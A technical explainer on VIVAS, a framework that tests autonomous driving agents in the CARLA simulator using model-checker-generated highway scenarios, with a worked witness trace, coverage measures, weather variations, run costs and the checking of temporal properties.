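ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a fault in the car, requires a set of scenarios that sufficiently covers the conditions in which the system is meant to operate. Birkemeyer and Schaefer note that it gives no concrete criterion for "sufficiently". The standard also requires testers to reduce the number of hazardous scenarios, and in their review of 150 articles they found no method that met both requirements. Combinatorial methods spread tests across the space of scenarios without regard to the system under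 test, while optimisation methods use knowledge of the system to look for critical cases. The highway grid is mostly combinatorial, since the only information about the system it uses is the ego's braking distance.

### Counting neurons

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that became active in at least one test. It measures activity inside the network rather than the traffic around the car, and testers can compute it without a symbolic model or a list of situations. It seems a natural choice because testers of ordinary software similarly count the lines of code that their tests have executed.

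Neuron coverage is weak evidence about safety. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which higher neuron coverage did not necessarily lead to the discovery of more faults. The paper explains that active neurons are not tied to the objects, distances and sequences of events that safety requirements concern, or to the component interactions and series of individually plausible decisions that cause many failures. A drive along an empty road with varied scenery could activate a large share of a network's neurons without testing whether the car brakes for another vehicle.

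Zheng and colleagues recommend measuring coverage over a symbolic description of the world, as the grid does on a small scale. Besides positions and changes of position, they want tests to cover known types of failure, hazardous combinations of conditions, and the limits of what the system is supposed to handle. The highway criterion omits these last three. Their recommendation comes from a research agenda and still needs experiments to show that symbolic coverage finds more faults.

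Unlike abstract coverage, neuron coverage depends on the system under test. Goyal and colleagues point out that abstract coverage is the same for every driving agent because VIVAS computes it from the symbolic model alone. It describes the tests, so a tester learns nothing about an agent from it.

### Comparing the list with real traffic

Alexander and colleagues argued in a 2015 paper, which de Gelder and colleagues discuss, that a useful measure should be a percentage and that 100% should be achievable in practice. The number of kilometres driven does not meet these requirements because it has no upper limit. The VIVAS criterion meets them only because the engineers decide in advance what belongs on the list.

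Some coverage measures for scenario databases, which collect situations from recorded driving, estimate what is still missing, but this makes 100% coverage unachievable in practice. Glasmacher and colleagues represent each recorded scenario as a region in the space of parameters. They extrapolate the eventual size of the covered space from the rate at which new scenarios enlarge it. Coverage is the present size divided by that estimate, and it reaches 100% only with infinite data. The estimate depends on an assumed growth curve, but it at least allows for situations that nobody has listed.

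De Gelder and colleagues also describe measures that compare a list of scenarios directly with recordings. One is the percentage of recorded moments described by at least a given number of scenarios. Another is the percentage of relevant road users that appear in at least one scenario. A recorded motorcycle that appears in none of the scenarios would lower the second percentage but not the VIVAS figure.

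Recordings also indicate how often each situation occurs, which safety engineers call exposure. The car-safety standard ISO 26262 sorts situations into exposure classes, from "incredible" to almost certain to happen during a single drive, and the probability differs by roughly a factor of ten between neighbouring classes. The VIVAS count gives all 144 scenarios equal weight, so a test campaign that misses one common cut-in gets the same score as one that misses a manoeuvre few drivers will ever see.

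Engineers could apply these measures to the highway grid without changing the model checker. They would translate recorded highway traffic into cells, as VIVAS already does with simulator recordings. They would then count how often nearby cars were outside every cell and identify common changes of configuration that are absent from the 144. This would reveal missing positions and combinations, but not the missing speeds, because the translation into cells discards speed.

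## Finding a witness trace with the model checker

Each of the 144 abstract scenarios specifies where the two other cars should be at two moments, but not how fast they drive, when they change lane or how long the manoeuvre takes. In VIVAS, the model checker nuXmv fills in these details with a separate search for each scenario.

### From scenario to trap property

In one of the scenarios, which later led to a crash in CARLA, car 1 is ahead of the ego on the left while car 2 is beside it on the right. Later, both cars are ahead of the ego in its own lane. Let A stand for the first configuration (cells 1 and 5) and B for the second (both cars in cell 2). The trap property is:

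¬F(A ∧ X(F(B)))

Any counterexample to this denial must reach A and, at least one step later, B. It gives the position, speed and lane of every vehicle at every step. To require A in the first state, an engineer would leave out the first F, because a predicate with no temporal operator in front of it refers to that state.

Software testers used this technique long before anyone applied it to driving. Black, Ammann and Ding (2002), in *Model Checkers in Software Testing*, credit it to several earlier groups, including Callahan, Schneider and Easterbrook, who generated a test for each block in a partition of a program's input space. The term "trap property" comes from Gargantini and Heitmeyer (1999), in *Using Model Checking to Generate Tests from Requirements Specifications*. By 2009 the literature was large enough to fill a 47-page journal survey, *Testing with model checkers* (Fraser, Wotawa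 and Ammann, 2009).

In that earlier work, the model is usually the specification of the program under test, so a counterexample contains both the inputs and the correct outputs. In the reactor safety system that Black and colleagues use as an example, a trace shows when the operator switches the reset on and off and whether the system should be injecting water at each step. Testers need nothing else to judge the result. In a highway trace, the ego vehicle's behavior is only a rough guess at how the agent drives. The trace therefore contains no correct outputs, and VIVAS still needs the temporal properties to reach a verdict.

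### Unrolling the model

Goyal and colleagues used nuXmv's bounded model checking algorithm. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (2003), in *Bounded Model Checking*, explain the method, which Biere and others had proposed four years earlier for checking computer chips. The algorithm looks for a counterexample of at most k steps and increases k until it finds one or runs out of resources. For a given k it works as follows:

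1. It makes k + 1 copies of the model's variables, one for each state from s<sub>0</sub> to s<sub>k</sub>. In the printed highway model, every vehicle has seven variables that can change over time, so each state has 21. With k = 5 that makes 126 unknowns, plus six constants whose values the checker may choose.
2. It writes down the conditions under which these copies form a run. The first must be an allowed starting state, and each pair of neighbours must obey the transition rule. The INVAR constraints apply to every copy.
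3. It adds the scenario, which requires A to hold in one copy and B in a later one. For k = 5 there are 15 such pairs of copies.
4. It passes the whole formula to a solver. If some set of values makes the formula true, those values are the witness trace. If none does, k goes up by one.

For k = 5 the formula is:

I(s<sub>0</sub>) ∧ T(s<sub>0</sub>, s<sub>1</sub>) ∧ … ∧ T(s<sub>4</sub>, s<sub>5</sub>) ∧ [A(s<sub>i</sub>) ∧ B(s<sub>j</sub>) for some i < j ≤ 5]

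Here I stands for the starting conditions and T for the transition rule. The result is a large constraint problem with a fixed number of unknowns and no temporal operators.

For a chip, all the unknowns are bits, so a SAT solver is enough. A SAT solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. It guesses a value for one variable, derives whatever follows, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. Modern SAT solvers also record which combination of guesses caused the contradiction, so they never try it again. Biere and colleagues say this learning is one reason the solvers are fast.

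Positions and speeds are real numbers, so the highway model needs a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which combines a SAT solver with procedures for arithmetic. The SAT solver might try a combination in which cars 1 and 2 both change lanes in the fourth second. The arithmetic procedures then check whether any positions and speeds fit that combination, and if none do, the SMT solver rules it out.

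A finite trace is enough here because A and B each have to hold only once. A scenario such as "car 1 stays behind the ego for ever" would need an infinite run, which bounded model checking can represent only as a loop that returns to an earlier state and repeats from there. The highway model has no such loops, since the ego's position grows by 5 metres every second. The search also doesn't check whether the trace can continue after its last step, so a witness trace could end in one of the model's dead ends, where no next state satisfies the constraints. This hardly matters for a test, because both configurations have occurred by then.

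### One scenario by hand

The example scenario can be solved by hand. The ego starts at 0 metres, reaches 5 m/s in the first second and holds that speed, so from step 1 onwards its position at step t is 5t − 2.5 metres. At 5 m/s its braking distance is 2.72 metres, so cell 1 extends from 9.72 to 23.72 metres ahead of it. Goyal and colleagues do not give the bounds of cells 2 and 5, so the calculation below assumes they match those of cells 1 and 4, their neighbours at the same distance along the road.

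Car 1 has to get 9.72 metres ahead before A can hold. If it accelerates as hard as the model allows, it is 0.3 metres ahead after one second, 3.7 after two and 10.3 after three, so A can first hold at step 3. B has to come later, so the searches with k from 0 to 3 all fail.

No witness trace exists with k = 4, because A would have to hold at step 3 and B at step 4, and both cars would have to enter the ego's lane in the same second. A car changing lane keeps its speed and covers 5% less road. At best, car 1 goes from 22.8 to 34.2 metres, which is 16.7 metres ahead of the ego. Two vehicles in the same lane must be more than 7 metres apart, so car 2 would have to be less than 9.7 metres ahead of the ego, but cell 2 begins at 9.72 metres. Car 2 can't be in front of car 1 either, because it would need to be about 22 metres ahead of the ego and can't get beyond about 16.

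The four-step trace fails by less than 2 centimetres. An SMT solver rejects it because it computes with exact fractions, although the model is far less accurate than that. If Goyal and colleagues had chosen a loss of 4% for lane changes instead of 5%, four steps would have been enough.

With k = 5 there is a solution. All positions and leads are in metres, and a lead is the car's distance ahead of the ego:

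| Step | Ego position | Car 1 speed (m/s) | Car 1 position | Car 1 lead | Car 2 speed (m/s) | Car 2 position | Car 2 lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 3.7 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 12 | 22.8 | 10.3 | 10 | 21.8 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 11 | 34.3 | 16.8 | 6 | 29.8 | 12.3 |
| 5 | 22.5 | 11 | 44.75 | 22.25 | 6 | 35.5 | 13.0 |

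A holds at step 3. Car 1 is in the left lane and past the near edge of cell 1, while car 2 is in the right lane and 0.4 metres short of the point where it stops counting as beside the ego. Both cars change lane in the last second. At step 5 they are in the ego's lane with leads between 9.72 and 23.72 metres, so B holds.

The trace also has to obey every constraint in the model. Car 1's accelerations are 5.6, 5.6, 0.8, −1 and 0 m/s², and car 2's are 5.6, 5.6, −1.2, −4 and 0. All lie between the braking limit of −4.6 and the acceleration limit of 5.6, and neither car exceeds 12 m/s. During the lane change, the acceleration is zero as required, and the cars advance 10.45 and 5.7 metres, which are 95% of 11 and 6 metres. Neither car has changed lane before, so the countdown between lane changes doesn't block them. Each vehicle has a lane to itself until step 5, when car 2 is 13 metres ahead of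 the ego and car 1 is 9.25 metres ahead of car 2, both more than the required 7.

nuXmv may well have returned different speeds for this scenario. If it raised k one step at a time on the model as printed, its trace also had five steps.

### Witness, proof or timeout

A search can end with a witness trace, a proof that none exists, or no answer. Black and colleagues give an example of an impossible scenario from the reactor model, where a mechanically generated list of tests included one that required the system to be in its "too low" pressure mode while the water pressure was not low. Coverage of a list that contains such an item can never reach 100%.

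Bounded model checking by itself can only find a witness or time out. Each negative result from the solver rules out only witnesses of up to k steps, and the worked example has five negative results before the solver finds a witness. If the scenario is impossible, the algorithm keeps raising k until it times out.

For a system with finitely many states, there is a bound k at which the model checker can stop searching, which Biere and colleagues call the completeness threshold. For a claim that some state never occurs, the threshold is the number of steps needed to reach every reachable state. This number is hard to compute, so they suggest a safe overestimate, the length of the longest run that never repeats a state. In the highway scenario, this overestimate is infinite because no state ever repeats.

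Induction can prove impossibility without such a limit. One example is the claim G(¬braking), that the ego never brakes in the printed highway model. A bounded search for a counterexample would run until its timeout. A proof by induction shows that the claim holds at the start and that, if it holds at one step, it also holds at the next.

The second part fails at first. Suppose the ego is doing 10 m/s with a stationary car 25 metres ahead. Its rule does not make it brake yet, but one second later the car is 15 metres away and the ego brakes. The model never reaches this state, since its ego never exceeds 5 m/s, but the induction step covers every state that satisfies the claim, including unreachable ones. Looking back over more steps does not help, because the ego could have been cruising at 10 m/s for any length of time.

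The remedy is to prove the stronger claim that the ego's speed never exceeds 5 m/s. This holds at the start, when the ego is stationary. If it holds at one step, the 7-metre rule keeps every car too far away to trigger braking. The ego therefore accelerates to 5 m/s or stays there, so the claim also holds at the next step. The claim also implies that the ego never brakes.

Biere and colleagues call such a claim a strengthening inductive invariant and note that people typically have to find it by hand. Later algorithms such as IC3, available in nuXmv, look for one automatically. They may still never terminate on models with real-valued variables, because no algorithm can settle every question about infinite-state systems.

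Neither highway study had to prove a scenario impossible, because nuXmv eventually found a witness for all 144. When a campaign can't find a witness for every scenario, the reason matters. An impossible scenario points to a mistake in the list or the model, while one that timed out may only need more computing time. Both lower abstract coverage by the same amount, so the percentage can't be used to tell them apart. It would be sensible to run a proof algorithm on every scenario for which bounded search finds no witness.

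### How long the searches take

In the 2023 study, Goyal and colleagues limited each search to 200 seconds. No search reached the limit, and the average was under 10 seconds. All 144 searches together therefore took less than 24 minutes, while the complete experiment, including 432 simulator runs, took about 22 hours.

Some searches were much harder in the 2025 study. Goyal and colleagues raised the time limit to 1,000 seconds, but nuXmv still exceeded it on two of the 144 scenarios. It found both witnesses within 1,300 seconds, so abstract coverage was 98.6% at the original limit and 100% with the extra time. They don't report an average search time. Even if every search had used the full 1,000 seconds, the total would have been 40 hours, compared with 6 to 12 days of simulation for each driving agent. The searches also need to be run only once, because all four agents can be tested on the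 same traces.

The increase probably comes from the new definition of the cells. Their edges now move with the ego's braking distance, which adds a non-linear term to the scenario itself, and such terms slow solvers down. According to FBK's *The nuXmv model checker*, nuXmv handles infinite-state models through tight integration with the SMT solver MathSAT5. For the non-linear model, Goyal and colleagues switched to Microsoft's Z3 solver because it performed better. According to the same FBK page, nuXmv's licence covers only non-commercial or academic use, so a carmaker would need a separate agreement or a different model checker.

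The non-linear terms may have been avoidable. In the printed model, the ego's braking distance is always either 0 or 2.72 metres. Writing these two values into the cell definitions and dropping the ego's unused braking rule would make the constraints linear without changing the model's runs. A model in which the ego brakes would still need the squared term or a piecewise-linear approximation of it.

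Long manoeuvres also take longer to find, because every extra step adds 21 unknowns. The other cars start on opposite sides of the ego and must wait between lane changes. If a scenario requires car 1 to cross to the right-hand lane and later return to the left, the car must change lanes four times, which takes more than 20 steps. The two slowest scenarios were probably of this kind, although the study doesn't identify them.

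Biere and colleagues report a comparison by Compaq, which searched for bugs in the memory system of its Alpha processor. The older symbolic method, which computes the set of all reachable states, needed more than 17 hours to find a bug 25 steps deep, while bounded model checking needed 85 seconds. The advantage was much smaller for a bug 144 steps deep, which took the older method about 12 hours and bounded model checking about 3. Solvers have improved a great deal since then, but bounded search still works best when the situation can arise soon after the start.

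### One trace out of infinitely many

The five-step trace in the table is one of infinitely many. With everything else unchanged, car 1's speed at step 4 could be anything from just above 9.45 up to 12 m/s. The solver stops at the first solution it finds, which depends on the order of its guesses. The search does not favor traces with realistic driving or with traffic that is difficult for the system under test.

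The checker's solutions are consistently biased toward abrupt driving. Because k rises from zero, the checker returns a trace of the shortest possible length, and short traces tend to contain abrupt driving. At a more ordinary acceleration of 2 m/s², car 1 would need seven seconds to reach cell 1. The search stops well before it reaches traces that long, so the algorithm will not return gentle versions of the scenario, even though the scenario's definition allows them.

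Heimdahl, George and Weber (2004), in *Specification Test Coverage Adequacy Criteria = Specification Test Generation Inadequacy Criteria?*, measured how much this bias can weaken fault detection. They used the bounded model checker in NuSMV, the predecessor of nuXmv, to generate tests from trap properties for a model of an aircraft's flight guidance system from Rockwell Collins. They ran the tests on 100 versions of the model, each with one planted fault. Tests that made every variable take each of its values exposed 32 of the faults, tests that exercised every transition exposed 58, and random tests with the same computing effort exposed 66.

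The generated tests were barely more than one step long on average because most of them bypassed the system's decision logic. An aircraft has two of these systems, and the inactive one copies its state from the active one. In most tests, the system under test was the inactive one, and a message from the active one put it directly into the required state. When Heimdahl and colleagues added an invariant that kept the system under test active, the first set of tests exposed 46 faults instead of 32. The transition tests improved only from 58 to 59, and random testing still exposed more faults.

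Highway scenarios are less open to such shortcuts because they require two configurations in order, and the other cars must reach them by driving. An engineer who dislikes the traces can still use the same remedy and add constraints that exclude them, such as a lower acceleration limit for the other cars. Starting the search at a larger k achieves little, since the cars could finish the manoeuvre in five steps and then drive on.

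When a scenario uses real numbers, getting several different traces usually means ruling out more than the trace just found. Otherwise the solver can change car 1's speed from 11 to 10.99 m/s and return practically the same test. *On-the-Fly Counterexample Abstraction for Model Checking* describes a method that takes each counterexample, works out a class of equivalent ones, writes the class as an LTL formula and rules it out before the next search. This needs far fewer searches than collecting every counterexample first and sorting them into classes afterwards.

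On the highway, one class could contain all runs in which both cars enter the ego's lane in the same second. If C is a formula for that class, the next claim for the model checker is:

F(A ∧ X(F(B))) → C

The property requires every run containing the scenario to belong to the class, so a counterexample must contain the scenario but fall outside the class. One such counterexample has five steps. Car 1 moves into the ego's lane in the fourth second at 12 m/s and then slows to 8 m/s, while car 2 drives as before and follows it into the lane a second later. At the end, car 1 is 21.7 metres ahead of the ego and 8.7 metres ahead of car 2. The driving agent now faces two cut-ins in succession instead of a simultaneous one. The engineer's definition of the classes determines which tests count as different.

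Goyal and colleagues used one witness trace per scenario, then introduced variety by changing the weather and the starting positions. For future work, they suggest better sampling of the simulation parameters and ways to reach a given coverage with fewer model-checking runs.

A tester can save model checker runs by checking which other scenarios a trace already contains. In the five-step trace, the other cars start beside the ego on both sides, pass through A, are then ahead of the ego in the outer lanes, and end in B. If we count every ordered pair of configurations along the way, this trace is a witness for seven of the 4,096 possible scenarios. Black and colleagues used such overlaps in a flight guidance example to cut a set of 311 tests to 166 without losing coverage. For the highway, the saving would be small, since the searches take little computation compared with the simulations.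 Reusing one trace for seven scenarios would also test the driving agent in only one traffic situation, whereas seven searches might have produced seven.

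## Turning a witness trace into simulator runs

The five-step witness trace for the double cut-in gives the lane, position and speed of three vehicles at six moments. Before it can start, CARLA also needs a map, a place on the map, the height of the sun, the amount of rain, and instructions for what each car does between one whole second and the next. In VIVAS, a program called the concrete scenario generator supplies these. ESA describes it as "necessarily use-case specific", so engineers have to write a new one for each application.

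### From abstract values to numbers

A value in the symbolic model can represent a set of values in the simulator. Goyal and colleagues give the example of a model with only four times of day. The generator maps each one to a range of hours, then picks an exact time from that range. Dusk is 16:00–22:00, midnight is 22:00–04:00, and dawn is 04:00–10:00. The paper prints midday as 10:00–04:00, presumably a misprint for 10:00–16:00, which would divide the day into four equal ranges.

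The sampling method affects what the tests cover. Uniform random sampling makes every time in the range equally likely, so in a place where the sun sets at 18:00 and it is dark by 19:00, half of the "dusk" runs would take place at night. An expert could instead supply a distribution concentrated around sunset, or engineers could derive one from earlier simulator or real vehicle data.

Goyal and colleagues also mention Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next one. It estimates how a score, such as the smallest gap between the ego and another car, depends on the inputs. It then tries a value where the gap is likely to be small or where the estimate is still very uncertain. This can find failures in fewer runs, but it needs a numerical score rather than a pass or fail, and each choice has to wait for earlier results. Because it favours inputs likely to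 cause failures, the share of failed runs no longer indicates how often the agent fails at dusk.

Industry formats express such sets directly. ASAM's *Movement modifiers*, part of the documentation for the OpenSCENARIO traffic scenario standard, describes how a scenario author can give a car's speed as a range from 30 to 70 km/h.

The highway study used no random sampling. Its traces already contain speeds and distances as numbers, and Goyal and colleagues took the weather and starting positions from short fixed lists. All four agents therefore faced the same inputs. This makes the agents easier to compare but leaves values between the listed ones untested.

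### Commands for the other cars

The VIVAS generator writes Python code for CARLA's *ScenarioRunner*, a module that runs traffic scenarios written in Python or OpenSCENARIO. It reads the witness trace state by state and turns each step of each car into one of three behaviours: drive at a given speed for a given distance, change lane, or stand still for a given time.

ScenarioRunner organises these behaviours in a behaviour tree, a structure that builds long manoeuvres out of small actions. The leaves of the tree are actions, such as following the lane at 3 m/s, and conditions, such as having covered 2.6 metres. The branches control the order. A sequence starts each child when the previous one finishes, while a parallel branch runs all its children at once.

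A "drive" behaviour is a parallel branch with two leaves. One leaf keeps the car in its lane at 3 m/s, and the other measures the distance covered. The branch ends as soon as the car has covered 2.6 metres. Each car's behaviours run in sequence, and the two cars' sequences run in parallel.

For the double cut-in, the translation would look like this:

| Second of the trace | Car 1 | Car 2 |
|---|---|---|
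| 1 | 2.8 m at 5.6 m/s | 2.8 m at 5.6 m/s |
| 2 | 8.4 m at 11.2 m/s | 8.4 m at 11.2 m/s |
| 3 | 11.6 m at 12 m/s | 10.6 m at 10 m/s |
| 4 | 11.5 m at 11 m/s | 8.0 m at 6 m/s |
| 5 | Change lane to the right at 11 m/s | Change lane to the left at 6 m/s |

The distances come directly from the trace. Each step has a speed at its start and another at its end, and Goyal and colleagues do not specify which becomes the command. The table uses the speed at the end of the step.

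A driving behaviour ends once the car has covered a set distance, however long that takes. If a car accelerates faster or more slowly in CARLA than in the model, it therefore still changes lane at the planned place on the road, but earlier or later than planned. Stops are timed instead, so a car that is stationary for three states of the trace stands still for three seconds in CARLA, counted from when it has come to a halt.

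The commands also do not depend on what the ego does. Gamage and Gamage (2026), in *Compiling OpenSCENARIO 2.1 for Scenario-Based Testing in CARLA*, generate the same kind of tree, but in their example a truck accelerates until it is 10 metres ahead of the ego and only then cuts in. A car in the highway study tracks only the distance it has driven itself. The printed code also switches off collision avoidance for the other cars, so they do not brake for anything in their way.

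### Twelve metres for every lane change

Lane changes need the largest correction, because in the model they take one second and lanes have no width. In CARLA, the car drives 1.3 metres in its old lane, takes 9 metres to cross, and continues in the new lane until it has covered 12 metres in total. Goyal and colleagues found that CARLA's cars could not change lanes in a shorter distance at the speeds in these scenarios.

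A lane change covers the same 12 metres at every speed, so slow lane changes take far longer than planned. Only a car at the model's top speed of 12 m/s finishes in one second. Car 2 in the table needs two seconds at 6 m/s, and a car at 2 m/s, the speed in Goyal and colleagues' printed example, needs six. A lane change from a standstill, which the printed model allows, would never finish.

This can create an emergency that is not in the witness trace. Suppose a car 10 metres ahead of the ego, measured between their centres, leaves the ego's lane at 2 m/s. In the model, it is in the next lane one second later. In CARLA, it is still mostly in the ego's lane after two seconds, and an ego that held 5 m/s would have hit it by then. Goyal and colleagues describe a similar crash in their 2023 study, where Interfuser ran into a car that was slowly leaving its lane. Interfuser should have braked,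 but the danger arose from translating the trace into a simulator run.

### What the ego receives

VIVAS gives the agent that drives the ego only a route. The route file specifies the map, the starting point and a goal 200 metres straight ahead. The run ends when the ego reaches the goal or after 100 seconds of simulated time.

At 5 m/s the ego needs about 40 seconds to cover the 200 metres. Goyal and colleagues use this distance for every scenario, however long its witness trace, because the stretched lane changes make the other cars travel further than planned. Each car makes up to four lane changes in a scenario, and the authors confirmed in their runs that 200 metres left enough room for all of them.

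If the generator also translated the ego's states, the run would only replay the model checker's collision-free plan, and the neural network would not affect the result.

The drawback is that the other cars follow trajectories planned for a different driver. *A Driver-Vehicle Model* (2022) notes that parts of automated driving systems are non-deterministic, and argues that predefined trajectories are unlikely to account for the wide range of possible reactions. An agent may react differently to the same traffic in two runs.

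Saha and colleagues also assume that a tester can control only the route of the system under test, and the system may not follow even that. Some of their routes led the ego into the opposing lane to overtake, but the two agents they tested, one of which was Interfuser, stayed behind the vehicle in front. The highway study avoids this problem by using a route that stays in the ego's lane.

The road is a stretch of five-lane highway on CARLA's Town06 map. Goyal and colleagues chose it because it is the longest straight section on any CARLA map, and used only the middle three lanes to match the model.

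### Four kinds of weather and three starting positions

Each witness trace runs in four weather settings. CARLA measures cloud, rain and puddles on scales from 0 to 100.

| Setting | Sun above horizon | Cloud | Rain | Puddles | Difficulty for the cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet morning | 10° | 5 | 0 | 80 | Sun ahead, reflections in puddles |
| Sunset | 20° | 0 | 0 | 0 | Sun behind, glare from the cars in front |
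| Clear noon | 70° | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Night rain | −90° | 90 | 100 | 100 | Only headlamps and streetlights |

These four settings cover only a small part of the range of possible conditions. The "sunset" setting is actually late afternoon, since the sun takes more than an hour to sink 20 degrees. The study's list of settings omits CARLA's parameters for fog, wind and dust storms, although fog would be an obvious test for a camera. The settings also differ in several ways at once, so if an agent does worse in night rain than at noon, these runs cannot show whether the cause is the darkness, the rain or the puddles.

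One witness trace serves for all four weather settings, because in CARLA these settings change only the camera images and not how the cars move. Rain does not affect tyre grip or the laser scanner that three of the four agents also use. Goyal and colleagues therefore did not make weather a variable in the symbolic model, although they considered it, for example to represent weaker braking on slippery roads.

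If wet tarmac halved the model's braking limit, the ego's braking distance from 5 m/s would double from 2.7 to 5.4 metres. The cells ahead of the ego would move accordingly, and the model checker would have to search separately for each road condition. Rain in CARLA doesn't reduce grip, so a night-rain run tests whether the agent can see in the rain, but not whether it can stop on a wet road. Testers can simulate poor grip with friction triggers, which change the grip on part of the road and which Gamage and Gamage's compiler uses. They would also need to change the symbolic model to match.

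The rover's symbolic model, in contrast, includes the time of day, because on Mars the hour changes not only the pictures but also how long the motor electronics take to warm up and how much power the solar panels deliver. A condition belongs in the symbolic model if it changes what the vehicles can do, while the generator can add conditions that change only what they perceive afterwards.

The starting position also varies between runs. Both other cars start 4 metres behind the ego, level with it, or 4 metres ahead. The shift equals the average length of these cars and should compensate for the differences in vehicle dynamics.

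If CARLA reproduced the double cut-in exactly, the 3-metre margin around each cell would still let the scenario count as having happened at all three offsets. But the agent would face quite different situations. At the end of the trace, the nearer car would be 9, 13 or 17 metres ahead of the ego's centre, leaving a bumper-to-bumper gap of 5, 9 or 13 metres if both cars are four metres long. The two cars cutting in always shift together, so no run starts with one ahead of the ego and the other behind. Goyal and colleagues proposed that variation in 2023 but did not include it in the later study.

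Four weather settings and three offsets make 12 runs for each abstract scenario, or 1,728 runs per agent and 6,912 for all four.

### The simulator as a black box

VIVAS controls the simulator through a general Python interface with three functions, which set the inputs, run the simulation and return the trace. The rest of the framework does not depend on how the simulator works. Goyal and colleagues, for instance, have a prototype that controls CARLA through Scenic, a language for describing random traffic scenes, instead of through ScenarioRunner code.

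This simplicity increases computing time. The interface cannot save a run halfway and continue it in several directions, so all 12 runs of a scenario begin with three stationary cars.

For the Mars rover, the simulator's input is an XML file that contains the plan, the initial state, temperatures, solar fluxes and the positions of objects. According to Solenix, the simulator sets all the rover's subsystems and the environment to match the file before it starts.

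The generator converts cells of the rover's grid into coordinates by fixing the corner of cell (0,0) to a point on the terrain and rotating the grid. If cells are 3 metres across, the centre of cell (2,1) before rotation is 7.5 metres from that corner along one axis and 4.5 metres along the other.

The rover installation had more parts than the highway one. ESA lists six Docker containers, each of which packages a program with everything it needs to run. One held the VIVAS framework, three held the planning software, one held the 3DROV simulator, and one held the network that detects unusual objects. The containers exchanged files through a shared folder, and a Python script launched the tests.

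### What the runs cost

At 5 to 10 minutes a run, a single machine needs 6 to 12 days for one agent's 1,728 runs, and 24 to 48 days for all four agents.

The runs are independent, so the total time falls in proportion to the number of machines. Twelve machines would finish one agent's runs in 12 to 24 hours. Each machine needs its own graphics card, and Goyal and colleagues describe their NVIDIA RTX 2080 with 8 GB of memory as the minimum for running CARLA with these agents.

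Simulated time passes more slowly than real time because the agent's networks have to process every frame. Goyal and colleagues report the ratio of the two for each agent, and from it one can estimate how long the driving takes:

| Agent | Simulated seconds per real second | Real time for a 40-second drive to the goal | Real time for a run that reaches the 100-second limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interfuser | 0.19 | 3.5 min | 8.8 min |
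| TCP | 0.32 | 2.1 min | 5.2 min |
| TF++ WP Ensemble | 0.43 | 1.6 min | 3.9 min |
| LAV | 0.51 | 1.3 min | 3.3 min |

A run in which the ego gets stuck takes two and a half times as long as one in which it drives straight to the goal. Setting up the scenario also takes a long time. Even if every LAV run had reached the time limit, the driving would have taken 3.3 minutes, but no agent averaged less than 5 minutes. If the ratios cover only the driving, preparation took at least a third of LAV's time, so keeping the simulator and the map loaded between runs could save a lot of time.

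### Where to spend the runs

The 12 runs per scenario cover every combination of weather setting and offset, which is easy to analyse but inefficient. For Interfuser, 78 of the 144 scenarios happened under the best single combination, and 90 happened under at least one of the 12. The other 54 never happened, though they took up 648 runs, more than a third of the total.

It would be better to start with one run per scenario, at clear noon and with no offset. This takes 12 to 24 hours and shows which scenarios the translation can produce. Scenarios that did not happen should then be rerun with the other offsets, since for Interfuser the offset affected both coverage and crashes more than the weather did. If a scenario still does not happen, having an engineer look at it is probably more useful than running it again.

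Testers can plot coverage against the number of runs as their campaign progresses and stop adding variations when the curve flattens. Saha and colleagues plotted such a curve after running each of their configurations four times, with two initial scenes and two paths for each. Averaged over 200 random orders of the runs, the first 20 to 25 of the 80 runs covered 50 to 55% of the configurations, and all 80 covered 80%.

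That curve measures only coverage, and the agent can still fail in a scenario that has already occurred. Weather runs are most useful for finding such failures. Interfuser crashed in one run of the double cut-in in night rain, but not in the other three weathers. The rain may not have caused the crash, because the study ran each combination of scenario, weather and offset only once, and a non-deterministic agent might have crashed at noon on a second attempt.

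Some of the budget should therefore go to repeating identical runs. If an agent fails in a given situation one time in ten, a single run will miss the failure 90% of the time, and 12 repeats will still miss it 28% of the time. Repeating every run 12 times is not feasible, but five repeats of the 30 most important runs would take only 12 to 25 hours.

Near misses are also worth rerunning with slightly different inputs. Solenix describes VIVAS as evaluating properties quantitatively as well as qualitatively, to see whether a result holds when the inputs change slightly. If the ego stopped half a metre behind another car with a 4-metre offset, runs at 3.5 and 4.5 metres would be more informative than another run of a scenario in which no car came near it. Bayesian optimisation would be useful at this stage because it needs a score, and the gap between the cars provides one.

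Runs in which the ego is stuck can end early. Once the other cars have finished their commands and the ego has stood behind one of them for 20 seconds, the ego is unlikely to move before the run ends. If this happened 40 seconds into an Interfuser run, stopping there would save more than five minutes.

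## Checking the simulation traces against temporal properties

VIVAS evaluates temporal formulas on the recording of each CARLA run to answer two questions: whether the driving agent met its requirements, and whether the planned situation took place. Since either answer can be yes or no, there are four outcomes, which ESA labels as follows:

| Requirement | Scenario | ESA's label | What the tester has to do |
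|---|---|---|---|
| Met | Happened | OK | Count the scenario as covered |
| Broken | Happened | KO | Report a failure in a situation that the test plan called for |
| Met | Did not happen | WARNING | Leave the run out of coverage and look for a mismatch between the symbolic model and the simulator |
| Broken | Did not happen | WARNING | Investigate the failure, then find out why the run departed from the plan |

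Goyal and colleagues report the failures in the last row because they are real, even though the scenario did not occur. Counting the runs in the third row as passes would be wrong, because an agent can avoid hitting the car ahead by never moving.

The highway study has two requirements, F(goal) and G(¬crash), and a run can satisfy one while violating the other. For example, some agents hit a car and then drove on to the goal.

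VIVAS also evaluates the requirements and the scenario separately, without comparing their timing. If the ego hits a car at 8 seconds and the planned cut-in happens at 30 seconds, the run counts as a failure in a compliant scenario, although the cut-in did not cause the crash. Let A and B again stand for a scenario's two configurations. A tester can use the formula F(A ∧ F(crash)) to find the crashes that came after the first configuration. Requiring the crash to come after B as well would be too strict, because in the double cut-in that Interfuser failed, the collision happened while the second car was still changing lane, before both cars were in front.

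### From positions to predicates

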